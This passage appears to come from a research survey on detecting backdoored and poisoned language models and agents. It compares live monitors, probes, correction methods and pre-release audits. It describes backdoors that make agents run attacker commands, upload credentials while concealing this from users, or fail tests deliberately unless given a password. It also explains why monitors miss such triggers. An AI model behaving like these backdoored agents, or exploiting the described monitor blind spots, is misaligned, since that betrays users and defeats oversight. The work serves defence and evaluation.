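A monitor that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. At the threshold meant for 10%, it caught about a tenth of them.

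Two other monitors, by contrast, raised more false alarms than intended. Their thresholds were meant to give a 10% false alarm rate, but the monitor that read the activations at the last token raised false alarms on 18.7% of the cases with safe attempts, and the one that combined these activations with information from the text did so on 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been only about 0.2%. The thresholds probably failed because the new tasks produced different scores.

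Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 harmful cases, and labels the result as insufficiently supported because it had only 38. The monitor caught none of them. Its true recall could still be as high as about 9%, but even that would not make the monitor look useful. The test also differs from a service that runs each task once, because it used ten attempts per case.

Two of Gao's other tests were more favourable. At thresholds meant for 5% false alarms, monitors that combined text and activations caught 64% of high-stakes requests, with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and 72% of requests that a model would refuse, with a rate of 2.4%. A monitor that used only the text caught 38% of the high-stakes requests. A fourth test had only 23 independent harmless examples for calibration, too few even for a 10% target, so Gao set no threshold. None of the four tests involved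 a backdoor.

### Probes for mistaken tool calls

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained linear probes to detect mistakes in language models' calls to outside tools, such as a wrong value or a missing piece of information. They measured how many false alarms the probes raised when catching 90% of these mistakes. The mistakes were ordinary errors, not the effects of poisoning.

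One study gave each of 18 models 750 tasks and left the models that made the most mistakes out of its comparison of the probes. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. When set to catch 90% of the mistakes, however, probes in the later layers of 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of correct calls on average. For models with around 8 billion parameters, the average was between 50% and 60%.

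The larger models made mistakes in about 11% of their calls, so roughly one alarm in four would be correct. That might be acceptable if the response to an alarm were to ask the model to check its work. At the same rates of recall and false alarms, a service with 10 attacks in a million requests would find that about one alarm in 38,000 was real.

The false-positive rate also depended on how developers had fine-tuned the model. Yeats and colleagues compared a general assistant and a tool-using model, both fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter base. When the probes caught 90% of mistakes, the false-positive rate was 15% to 35% for the general assistant and 50% to 60% for the tool-using model. An operator who fine-tunes a model therefore has to measure its probe's false-positive rate again.

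### No triggered examples to calibrate with

Developers of misuse monitors can measure both false alarms and missed misuse. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for some of their probe comparisons so that each monitor would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then counted the known jailbreaks it missed. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label the harmful and harmless parts of their conversations. Such labels contain mistakes, but developers can use them to estimate how much recall they lose by raising the threshold.

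A defender looking for an unknown backdoor can measure only the false alarms. Moving the threshold from 1% to 0.01% might reduce recall slightly or almost to zero, and the defender can't tell which from harmless data. On Gao's AgentDojo test, the monitor that caught nothing at the 5% setting also raised no false alarms, so someone with only the harmless cases would have thought it was working perfectly.

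In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) makes the same distinction for a detector that measures the Mahalanobis distance of an image's activations. Calibrating on clean images limits the false-positive rate but doesn't guarantee that the method will detect triggered images. When an image's distance exceeds the threshold, the method replaces its activations with an average from clean images outside the attacker's chosen class. This reduced the average success rate of four attacks to 7%. The false-positive target was 10%, so the method would also alter the activations of about one clean image in ten.

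Yu chose that target, along with other settings, using a separate set of triggered images. *IDEA* likewise chose its score formula after seeing results on five kinds of backdoor. Defenders who copy these settings don't need triggered examples of their own, but they assume that their backdoor resembles the ones in the experiments.

### Rules that combine several signals

Requiring two detectors to flag a request before acting on it can reduce false alarms. If each flags 2% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.04% of them. But recall also falls. If each detector independently catches 90% of attacks, the pair will catch only 81%.

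Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a monitor on this principle. A small neural network reads the outputs of a model's attention layers and estimates, for each token, which of 23 elements are present, such as "threaten", "taxation" and "build trust". People write rules in terms of these elements. The rule for a fake tax-authority scam requires both "threaten" and "taxation" to appear somewhere in the conversation, so an ordinary question about taxes shouldn't trigger it.

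GAVEL tested nine rules on Mistral 7B, using conversations written by a language model. The test for each rule included 500 harmless conversations on a closely related subject, such as questions about ethnic cultures for the rule against racism. No rule had a false-positive rate above 2%, and most had a rate near zero. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse had an average false-positive rate of 7%. GAVEL's other scores imply that it caught about 92% of the misuse on average.

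GAVEL's results on general conversations were less consistent. It flagged 0.8% of those in the DialogueSum collection but 8.8% of those in UltraChat. At the UltraChat rate, a service with a million conversations a day would get 88,000 false alarms daily. A rule's elements can come from different parts of a conversation, so long conversations have more chances to satisfy the rule by accident.

GAVEL added only 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that the model needed for each token. But Rozenfeld and colleagues calibrated it with examples of misuse and didn't test it on backdoors. Someone also has to describe the unwanted behaviour in advance to write a rule. A company could write a rule to catch an agent sending out passwords, but it would be hard to write one for a backdoor that changes a single number in a report.

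### A slower check after the first alarm

Another way to reduce false alarms is to check each alarm again using different evidence. *IDEA* does this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It first measures the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations at each step, using a threshold that flags nearly all triggered steps and about 5% of clean ones for the second check.

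A second check reruns the agent on those steps with different user instructions, such as a request to click a different button, and with parts of the screen blurred. On a normal step, a new instruction should change the agent's internal state a lot. If it hardly changes the state, or if blurring one unrelated region changes it a lot, that region may contain a trigger.

The second check cleared about six in seven of the clean steps that reached it. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the final rate was between 0.6% and 0.8%, and the system caught between 90% and 100% of the triggered steps, depending on the backdoor. The distance measurement alone, with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, caught only 53% of the triggered steps for the hardest backdoor. On two backdoored models that were not used in designing the system, the full system caught 98% and 88%.

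The first measurement added 0.034 seconds to a step that normally took 0.65 seconds. The second check took 0.79 seconds, but so few clean steps needed it that the average delay was 9% to 10%. Calibration took about 400 clean steps, and when only 200 were used, recall on one backdoor fell from 88% to 72%.

These are some of the best results for a live backdoor detector, but the false alarms would still add up. At a rate of 0.7%, a million clean steps would produce 7,000 false alarms. If errors at different steps were independent, 13% of harmless 20-step tasks would include at least one. A stricter false-alarm target of 0.5% reduced average recall from 97% to 84%, and recall on the hardest backdoor fell to 57%.

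*IDEA* sends its remaining alarms to a person, along with the region of the screen that seemed to control the action. For three of the backdoors, the centre of that region was inside the trigger in at least 86% of correct alarms, which should make those alarms quicker to review. For a fourth, the figure was only 49%. A person will usually take much longer than 0.79 seconds to decide, and meanwhile the operator must either delay a step that is probably harmless or let a possible attack go ahead.

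## Why detection after deployment can come too late

While a reviewer decides whether an alarm is real, the poisoned model may still be serving everyone else. This is part of a broader argument against relying on live monitoring, which has five premises:

1. A backdoor that nobody has triggered gives a live monitor little to detect.
2. The first evidence of it is therefore often the first attack.
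3. Nobody can undo some kinds of harm.
4. By the time of the alarm, other people may have copied the model or built on it.
5. Repairing a poisoned model is slow.

If all five claims are true, a monitor can raise a correct alarm and still fail to prevent most of the damage. But some of the claims are weaker than others, and how much they matter depends on what happens in the minutes and days around the first attack.

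### Three delays

The first delay runs from the model's release to the first use of the trigger. It may last for years and does no harm in itself, but more people come to depend on the model during it. The second runs from the trigger to the alarm, and can last from a few milliseconds to as long as someone takes to search old logs. The third runs from the alarm to an effective response, such as withdrawing the model.

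A simple model shows how much the second and third delays matter. Suppose a monitor catches each triggered use with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of exactly $k$ misses before the first alarm is $(1-p)^k p$, so the average number of misses is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^k p = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the model stays in service for $D$ days of review after the first alarm, with $r$ triggered uses a day, another $rD$ triggered uses occur. With $p = 0.6$, $r = 20$ and $D = 3$, the monitor misses an average of about 0.7 uses before its first alarm, and 60 more occur during the review. The first alarm comes on average two hours after the attacks begin, while the review takes 72 hours. A faster response would therefore help much more than a better detector.

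Automatic blocking reduces the second figure:

| Response to a flagged request | Attacks that succeed up to the first alarm | Attacks that succeed during the review |
|---|---|---|
| Record it and let it through | 1.7 | 60 |
| Block it | 0.7 | 24 |
| Block it and suspend the model | 0.7 | 0 |

The first row includes the request that raised the alarm, because nobody stopped it. In the second row, the monitor still misses 24 of the 60 triggered requests (40%).

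Suspending the model looks best here only because the table leaves out false alarms. At a million requests a day and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the service would shut down about every 14 minutes. An operator could instead suspend only the riskiest functions, such as running commands.

The review queue can also lengthen the second delay. If most alarms are false and reviewers have time to check only a random 5% of them, the chance that a triggered use leads to a reviewed alarm falls from 60% to 3%. The average number of triggered uses before a reviewer sees a real alarm then rises from 0.7 to 32.

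Assuming independence overstates the monitor's chance of eventually catching a backdoor. A trigger tends to affect a model in much the same way each time, so a monitor that misses it once will probably miss it again. At the extreme, a recall of 60% could mean that the monitor always catches six backdoors out of ten and never catches the other four. An operator would then have a 60% chance of stopping the first attack and a 40% chance of never getting an alarm.

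### Little to detect before the trigger

Backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft has pointed out. The security company AISLE built such models for *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. They repaired security flaws correctly in ordinary software projects, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted an extra line. The line only printed a message, but an attacker could have the model insert harmful code instead. The models recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for. A company that never worked on the kernel could use such a model for years without triggering the backdoor.

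Some backdoors leave very little trace in the activations until they are triggered. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes Lazarus, a technique that edits a model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Microsoft's researchers changed fewer than ten neurons and chose ones that rarely activate, so a monitor would record almost no activity from them on ordinary inputs.

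A long record without alarms is therefore weak reassurance. If a monitor with recall $p$ has checked $n$ independent requests and flagged none, the operator can be 95% confident that the share of triggered requests was below about $3/(np)$. For a million requests and a recall of 60%, this limit is about five in a million. But it applies only to past traffic, and an attacker can wait before using the trigger or choose one that has not yet occurred, such as a future date.

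Someone who examines the weights does not have to wait for the backdoor to activate. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), advanced AI agents can identify the Lazarus edits even while the backdoor is inactive.

### A backdoor that survived clean training

Hu and colleagues backdoored agents through pretraining, and their work shows how a developer can release a poisoned model despite doing everything after pretraining properly. The clean training after pretraining had three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Backdoors in earlier models, called sleeper agents, had already survived safety training, but the researchers who made those models planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. To plant a backdoor through pretraining, an outsider would have needed only the ability to publish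 text on the web.

The table gives the success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poisoned text, again counting a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| After this stage of clean training | Trigger: an ordinary file path | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

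Fine-tuning made the backdoor work. Right after pretraining, the attack rarely succeeded because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives its tasks. Someone who tested the model then could have used the right trigger and still seen few failures.

The ordinary trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", and it worked just as well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned text. The final success rate with this trigger also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% for the larger ones. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they trained was far smaller than a leading commercial model.

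The 92.7% is not the chance that a single run goes wrong. If every prompt had the same chance $s$ of producing the command on each attempt, then

$$1-(1-s)^{32} = 0.927$$

which gives $s \approx 0.08$. The prompts probably differed, and in that case the average chance per attempt must have been higher than 8%, though it could not have exceeded 92.7%. An agent that meets the trigger many times a day would soon issue the command even at the lower rate.

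### When the first alarm comes before the first harm

A low success rate per attempt helps the defender, because the trigger may appear several times before the attack works. Suppose the monitor detects the trigger itself, whether or not the model goes on to misbehave, and the operator acts on the first alarm. The chance that harm comes first is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,s}{p+(1-p)\,s}$$

With $p = 0.6$, this is 40% if the attack works every time and about 5% if it works 8% of the time. But a monitor that reacts only when the model is about to issue the command gives no such advance warning.

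Evidence can also appear before an attack if the attacker tests the trigger on a live service, or if an innocent user enters an ordinary trigger by accident. But an attacker who can download the model can test the trigger privately, without setting off anyone's monitor.

The second premise is stronger for a single victim than for everyone who uses the model, because the first attack on one company can be an early warning for the others if that company recognises the attack and tells them.

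### A wrong label, a leaked credential and an executed command

The time available to catch an error depends on the kind of harm it can cause. A wrong label does no harm until a person or machine acts on it. A moderator can remove a banned photograph an hour after a poisoned classifier approves it, with limited damage, but when a poisoned classifier in a car misreads a stop sign, the system has to correct the error before the car reaches the junction.

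The owner of a leaked credential, such as a password or access key, can cancel it to prevent further use, but cannot recover anything the attacker has already taken. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that steals such secrets. A malicious developer publishes a model with the code needed to load it. After a company fine-tunes the model on private data containing secrets and puts it online, the developer extracts the secrets by sending the model questions. The attack uses malicious code rather than poisoned data, but the timing problem is the same. An alarm must come before the answer goes out to protect the secret, because a later alarm only tells the company which credentials to cancel.

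An executed command can be worse because its effects may continue after the operator switches off the model. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the command would have downloaded and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time, so investigators may download a different version from the one that ran. Another language model classified 98.5% of the commands produced by the file-path trigger as able to work as written.

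Coding agents make this a practical concern because they edit files and run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make such agents run an attacker's code. These attacks enter after pretraining, through data or models that developers get from others. In the Lazarus demonstration, the agent ran the attacker's code with its existing permissions, so an agent with access to a company's files and business systems would give the attacker the same access. Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

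An agent's permissions also determine how much damage a missed attack can do. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restricting their outgoing network traffic and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. A command that would have downloaded a program does much less if the sandbox can't connect to the attacker's server. These precautions work even if no monitor detects the trigger, and they let an operator repair some harm that would otherwise be irreversible.

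### Copies and models built on them

The fourth premise hardly applies to a model that runs only on its developer's machines, because the developer can replace it for every customer. The premise is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies or force users to run a monitor.

Suppose 50 companies run copies of a poisoned model and only one has a monitor. Together they have 20 triggered uses a day, spread evenly, so the company with the monitor has one every two and a half days. If the monitor has a recall of 60%, its first alarm comes after about four days on average. By then the other companies have had about 80 triggered uses, and they will have more until they hear about the alarm and act on it.

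The backdoor may also spread to new models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned models on public sites as one way for triggered behaviour to reach other developers' agents. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning a poisoned base model on clean data may well leave the backdoor in place, and could even make it easier to trigger.

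Nobody knows how common this is. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a scan of 4.47 million model versions on the public site Hugging Face, which reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Some findings concerned possible backdoors in the network's structure. But no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger these, so the figures only indicate how many models need checking.

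### Withdrawal, retraining and unlearning

Withdrawing a hosted model is the fastest response, and it can take minutes. It stops further attacks through that service but leaves users without the model. Going back to an earlier version restores the service safely only if that version is clean. If the poison came from web text, the developer may have trained both versions on that text.

AI News similarly says that the main recourse for models flagged by a scanner that Microsoft built is to discard them. The developer then needs a replacement, and training one takes time. By the usual rule, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, on 100 billion tokens, this comes to $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations. If each GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, 64 of them could repeat the pretraining in about 26 hours. A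 model that needs $10^{25}$ operations would occupy 10,000 of the same GPUs for 29 days, before any later training and testing.

Retraining from scratch on clean data works against backdoors stored in a model's weights. In an experiment that Childress and colleagues describe, researchers reset all the weights of two backdoored image classifiers and retrained them on clean data. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 2%. A backdoor built into the network's structure still worked 96.2% of the time, because resetting the weights doesn't change the structure. To remove that kind of backdoor, the developer also has to replace the design.

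For a language model, finding the poisoned text may be harder than repeating the training. In the main experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned text was about half a million documents that read like ordinary technical writing. A filter that removed 99% of them would leave about 5,000. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the finished agent issued the attacker's command on 1.4% of triggered prompts. This backdoor is weak, and the researchers did not test so few documents with the file-path trigger, but the result explains why they think a filter would need to catch nearly all of the poisoned documents.

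The alternative to retraining from scratch is to train the existing model to stop responding to the trigger, a form of unlearning. This needs far less computation, but nobody can check the result without the trigger. Late detection can make this repair easier, because investigators may have the triggered input after an attack. They can train the model to respond to it correctly, then measure whether the backdoor still works on similar inputs.

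After finding a backdoor, the developer still has to work out which inputs trigger it. If the only known example is one file path, training the model to handle that path safely may not fix its behavior on every other path containing the same name. The model could also contain a second backdoor. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kill it with FIRE* that the people running a model often lack the data or computing power to modify it at all.

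### Blocking the first triggered request

The strongest objection to the argument that detection comes too late is that a monitor can catch an attack before it does harm. If an inline monitor detects the first triggered request, the attack fails, however long the backdoor has been in the model. The operator's first evidence of the backdoor is then a failed attack, and the operator has the trigger to study.

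This reply depends on the detector's recall. In the worked model, the detector has a 40% chance of missing the first triggered use. If an attack needs to succeed only once, only that chance matters, and the length of the review makes no difference. With IDEA, the detector for screen-operating agents, the chance would be at most about one in eight on most of its tests. With the probes and distance measures tested on unfamiliar backdoors in language models, it would often be far higher.

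Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's commands before they run. Whatever the trigger, the attack has to end in a command, and a separate program can examine every one. This is especially useful for triggers like the file paths they studied, because the operator cannot remove such paths from users' requests without breaking legitimate work. These checks can supplement an activation monitor, though they would not catch a harmful change that looks like a normal edit.

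### Correcting the answer with FIRE

Blocking a suspicious input is not always possible. A self-driving car, for example, must still respond to a suspicious road sign. Ahlers and colleagues designed FIRE for such cases. After another detector flags an input, FIRE changes the network's activations, but not its weights, to try to recover the right label.

The idea is that a trigger shifts the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the picture shows. If so, subtracting that shift should leave the activations of the original picture. FIRE works as follows:

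1. Before deployment, run 100 clean images through the network and average their activations at several layers.
2. For each flagged image, make an altered copy with blurring and changed colours. This tends to weaken the trigger more than the real object.
3. At each layer, update the average activations of all the flagged images so far, and of all their altered copies.
4. Estimate the trigger's direction from the differences between these averages, and subtract it from the flagged image's activations.
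5. Run the rest of the network. If the label changes, use the new label. Otherwise, try the next layer.

If $\mu_f$, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ are the averages for the flagged, clean and altered images, and $h$ is the activation vector of the current image, the estimate and the correction are

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_f-\mu_c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_f-\mu_a), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h - b$$

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with $\mu_f = (6, 1)$, $\mu_c = (2, 1)$ and $\mu_a = (3, 1)$. The differences $\mu_f - \mu_c$ and $\mu_f - \mu_a$ are (4, 0) and (3, 0), and their average is $b = (3.5, 0)$. Subtracting $b$ moves a flagged stop sign from (6.5, 4) to (3, 4). This removes most of the trigger's effect on the first number and leaves the second, which might help identify the sign, unchanged.

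The estimate is poor at first. With only one flagged image, $\mu_f - \mu_c$ includes everything that distinguishes that image from an average clean one, so the correction removes some of the image's real content along with the trigger. As more flagged images arrive, their individual features average out.

Ahlers and colleagues tested FIRE on 21 combinations of attack, data set and network, and compared it with two methods that alter the image. ZIP cleans it with an image-generating model, and ShrinkPad shrinks it and adds a border. Averaged over the 21 tests, the share of triggered images that received their correct label was as follows:

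| Method | First flagged image | Tenth flagged image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4% | 4% | |
| ZIP | 39% | 39% | 1.4–1.5 s |
| ShrinkPad | 52% | 52% | 3–5 ms |
| FIRE | 34% | 70% | 12–26 ms |

FIRE's speed matters in the driving example because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels less than 40 centimetres in 26 milliseconds, but about 19 metres in 1.4 seconds. However, FIRE got only about a third of the first images right, and the much simpler ShrinkPad did better. FIRE therefore weakens the argument that detection can come too late, but less for the first attack than for later ones.

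The method works much better once someone knows the trigger. The researchers gave it 100 pairs of images, one with the trigger and one without, and corrected the activations at whichever layer worked best. In 10 of the 21 tests, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones, and the largest gap was 13 points. An operator who has identified the trigger could use a correction like this as a temporary repair while training a replacement.

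Suppose an operator used FIRE during the three-day review in the earlier example. The monitor would miss 24 of the 60 triggered images and flag 36. If FIRE corrected 70% of the flagged images, 25 images would get the right label and 35 the wrong one. Blocking the flagged images instead would leave 24 images with wrong labels and 36 with none. Correction is better only where getting no label is worse than a 30% chance of getting a wrong one.

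FIRE also needs an unusually precise detector. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, its accuracy on the tenth image fell by only about 4 percentage points. But if nearly all the alarms are false, as they would be when attacks are rare, the average of the flagged images is close to the clean average and barely reflects the trigger. The search for a changed label can also replace a falsely flagged image's correct label with a wrong one.

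All these tests used image classifiers. A backdoor in an agent may affect a whole sequence of words and actions, where FIRE has no single correct label to restore. Correction is also less necessary for an agent, because refusing to run a suspicious command is usually acceptable.

### Which alarms come too late

An alarm is too late if the attacker achieves their aim before anyone acts on it. A backdoor that steals a key or installs a program may only need to work once. A monitor that only logs such an attack is almost always too late, but one that blocks requests can prevent it by detecting the first trigger.

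Other attacks must succeed many times to be worthwhile. A backdoor that makes a shopping assistant favour one brand, for example, might have to influence thousands of purchases. A review that took three days and let 60 of these purchases through would still defeat the attack, even if the monitor missed the first dozen.

The case for detecting poisoning before deployment is strongest when a model's weights will be published, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies, and some of their users will never hear about a later alarm. Finding a backdoor before publication keeps it from reaching those users.

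## Checking a model before release, and how it compares with monitoring

Developers, public model hubs and companies that download models can all check a model for backdoors before anyone relies on it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware scanning as part of the first line of defence. But a poisoned model's files may contain no malicious code, because the hidden behaviour is in the weights, so an auditor has to examine the weights, the model's outputs or its activations.

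| What the auditor examines | What the auditor needs | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The weights, and usually examples of clean and backdoored models | The weights lack the patterns that known backdoors leave |
| Weights against a benign twin | The original model, and a clean model trained in the same way as the suspect | The weights moved no further than clean training would move them |
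| Outputs at high temperature | The weights, and a program that recognises a bad output | The bad output is rare on the prompts tried |
| Activations against a clean relative | The weights, a clean public model and a wide range of prompts | The two models process those prompts similarly |

None of these results proves that a model has no backdoor.

### A hidden tool call that began in 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried several checks on the same backdoor. They trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to do software tasks by issuing commands. The agents did as asked when the system date was before 2026, but when it was 2026 they also issued a command to upload the user's credentials to an outside address, which did not exist in the experiments. They issued the extra command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test none of their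 replies to the user mentioned it. When the researchers put the same command in the original model's history, that model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

The final training loss did not indicate how well the attack worked. Four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with losses within 0.007 of each other, but the attack succeeded 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7% of the time. These losses were averaged over all the data, so methods that track the loss on each example might still detect the attack.

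Alignment benchmarks, which test properties such as truthfulness and bias, did not reveal the backdoor either. The researchers compared each poisoned model with a benign twin, trained the same way but without the poisoned data. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the larger poisoned model scored 55.6% and its twin 55.3%. The original model scored 67.0%, so an auditor without the twin might have blamed poisoning for a drop that came from ordinary fine-tuning. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, the poisoned models did better than their twins. On a bias test, the larger poisoned model scored 7.7 points lower than its twin, but the smaller one scored only 1.6 points lower.

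These benchmarks measure average behaviour, so they can miss a backdoor that activates only when a trigger is present. Pallakonda and colleagues propose stress tests that vary the context, the tools and other conditions of use, but do not specify how to build these tests.

### Sampling at high temperature

A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a number $z_i$ and converts these numbers into probabilities:

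$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Suppose there are only two candidates for the next token, and the one that would begin a hidden command has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, its probability rises to about 1 in 100. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can therefore run ordinary prompts at a high temperature and check for unexpected output.

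This worked on all six poisoned models in the SilentCall study. They issued the upload command on at most 0.6% of untriggered prompts with no randomness in the output, and on between 2% and 4% at a temperature of 2. The benign twins never issued it in 12,000 high-temperature trials. The researchers suggest flagging a model if the command appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials.

However, they found the command by searching for its exact text, which an auditor wouldn't know. A general detector of dangerous commands could replace the search, but it would have to flag very few legitimate commands. The best detector they built with an open model flagged 1.73% of them. At that rate, a clean model would exceed the 0.5% threshold too.

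If 3,000 trials produce no bad output, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of bad output is below 0.1% on similar prompts at the same temperature, but the model could still produce bad output every time the trigger is present.

### Comparing the weights with a benign twin

All fine-tuning changes the weights, so an auditor needs to know how much change is normal. Pallakonda and colleagues measured it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

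$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(x) - F_{\text{original}}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of a matrix's weights that are at most $x$. If 40% of the weights are at most 0.01 in the original matrix and 40.67% are in the suspect one, the gap at that point is 0.0067. The researchers calculated $D$ for many of each model's weight matrices and took the highest value.

| Model | Benign twin | Poisoned model | Ratio | Ratio after equal numbers of training steps |
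|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The last column matters because the poisoned models trained on more data and for longer. The researchers suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but that threshold would miss the larger poisoned model at equal numbers of steps. The model would still have been detectable from its activations on 500 ordinary prompts, which had moved 1.20 times as far from the original model's as its benign twin's had. For the smaller model, that ratio was only 1.04. There was only one benign twin of each size, so it isn't possible to tell how much these ratios vary by chance.

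A model hub could train such a twin, but it would have to rely on the publisher's account of how the suspect model was made. A dishonest publisher could misstate this, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how much a mismatched twin would distort the result.

Some weight checks work without a clean reference model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues used AI agents to build such a detector for Lazarus, the Microsoft technique that edits a few neurons directly. It flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. That suits checking a model already under suspicion better than screening a whole hub, where most models are likely to be clean. If one model in a thousand contained such an edit, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Zeng and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with the original it is reportedly derived from, because fine-tuning changes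 weights broadly, whereas these edits make large changes to a few.

### Checking adapter files

Many people share only an adapter, a small file of changes to an existing model. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin ones:

$$\Delta W = BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ might have 16 columns and $A$ might have 16 rows. The adapter then stores 131,072 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million, so it is quick to inspect.

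In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor is often a simple rule, so it should concentrate the weight change $\Delta W$ in few directions. They calculated the singular values of $\Delta W$, which measure how strongly it acts in each independent direction, and divided the largest by their sum. This ratio is 0.31 for singular values of 5, 4, 4 and 3, and 0.75 for 12, 2, 1 and 1. Their detector combines the ratio with four other statistics for each of four matrices in one layer. For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

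The detector then classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters correctly in every family. With only 50 clean examples, though, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 6%. The training and test adapters also had the same two triggers, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector.

Weight checks that work on one model may not work on another. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a weight statistic that perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a related model with 7 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected it more than the poison did.

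A test of behaviour transferred better, since the threshold from the smaller model also worked on the larger one. The adapters classified prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model, and the trigger, a citation of an internet standard (an RFC), made them label an attack harmless. Lelle put various phrases before the prompts and measured how often the classification changed. On the smaller model, the test's AUROC was 1.0 when some of the phrases were close to the trigger, and about 0.92 otherwise.

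Still, an auditor has to choose test phrases well. One adapter approved attacks 96% of the time after a reference to any RFC, but only 17% after similar citations of other standards. An auditor who tried a few technical citations could therefore miss the backdoor.

The security company CrowdStrike has also developed a two-stage approach to finding backdoored adapters before deployment, described in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026). CrowdStrike tested its own method, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent evaluation would be.

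### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* takes a different approach. Like Kumar's activation-difference features, it compares the activations of two models, but the clean model doesn't have to be the suspect's direct ancestor. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor.
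2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and save its activations at the last token of each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts resemble the suspect's.
4. Run a wide range of other prompts through both models.
5. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ, and read the ones at the top.

The third step minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

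over the $N$ prompts $x$ and the layers $l$. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, but it gets no examples of the trigger and so doesn't learn the backdoor. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts related to the trigger, including some that don't activate it.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on a different subject. The group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. Neither group met the condition for the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top could guess that prompts combining the two subjects were worth trying next.

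The method worked to some extent on all eight backdoors tested. Its rankings scored from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order, on a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. The method also ranked multiple-choice questions highly for a model that deliberately failed them unless given a password.

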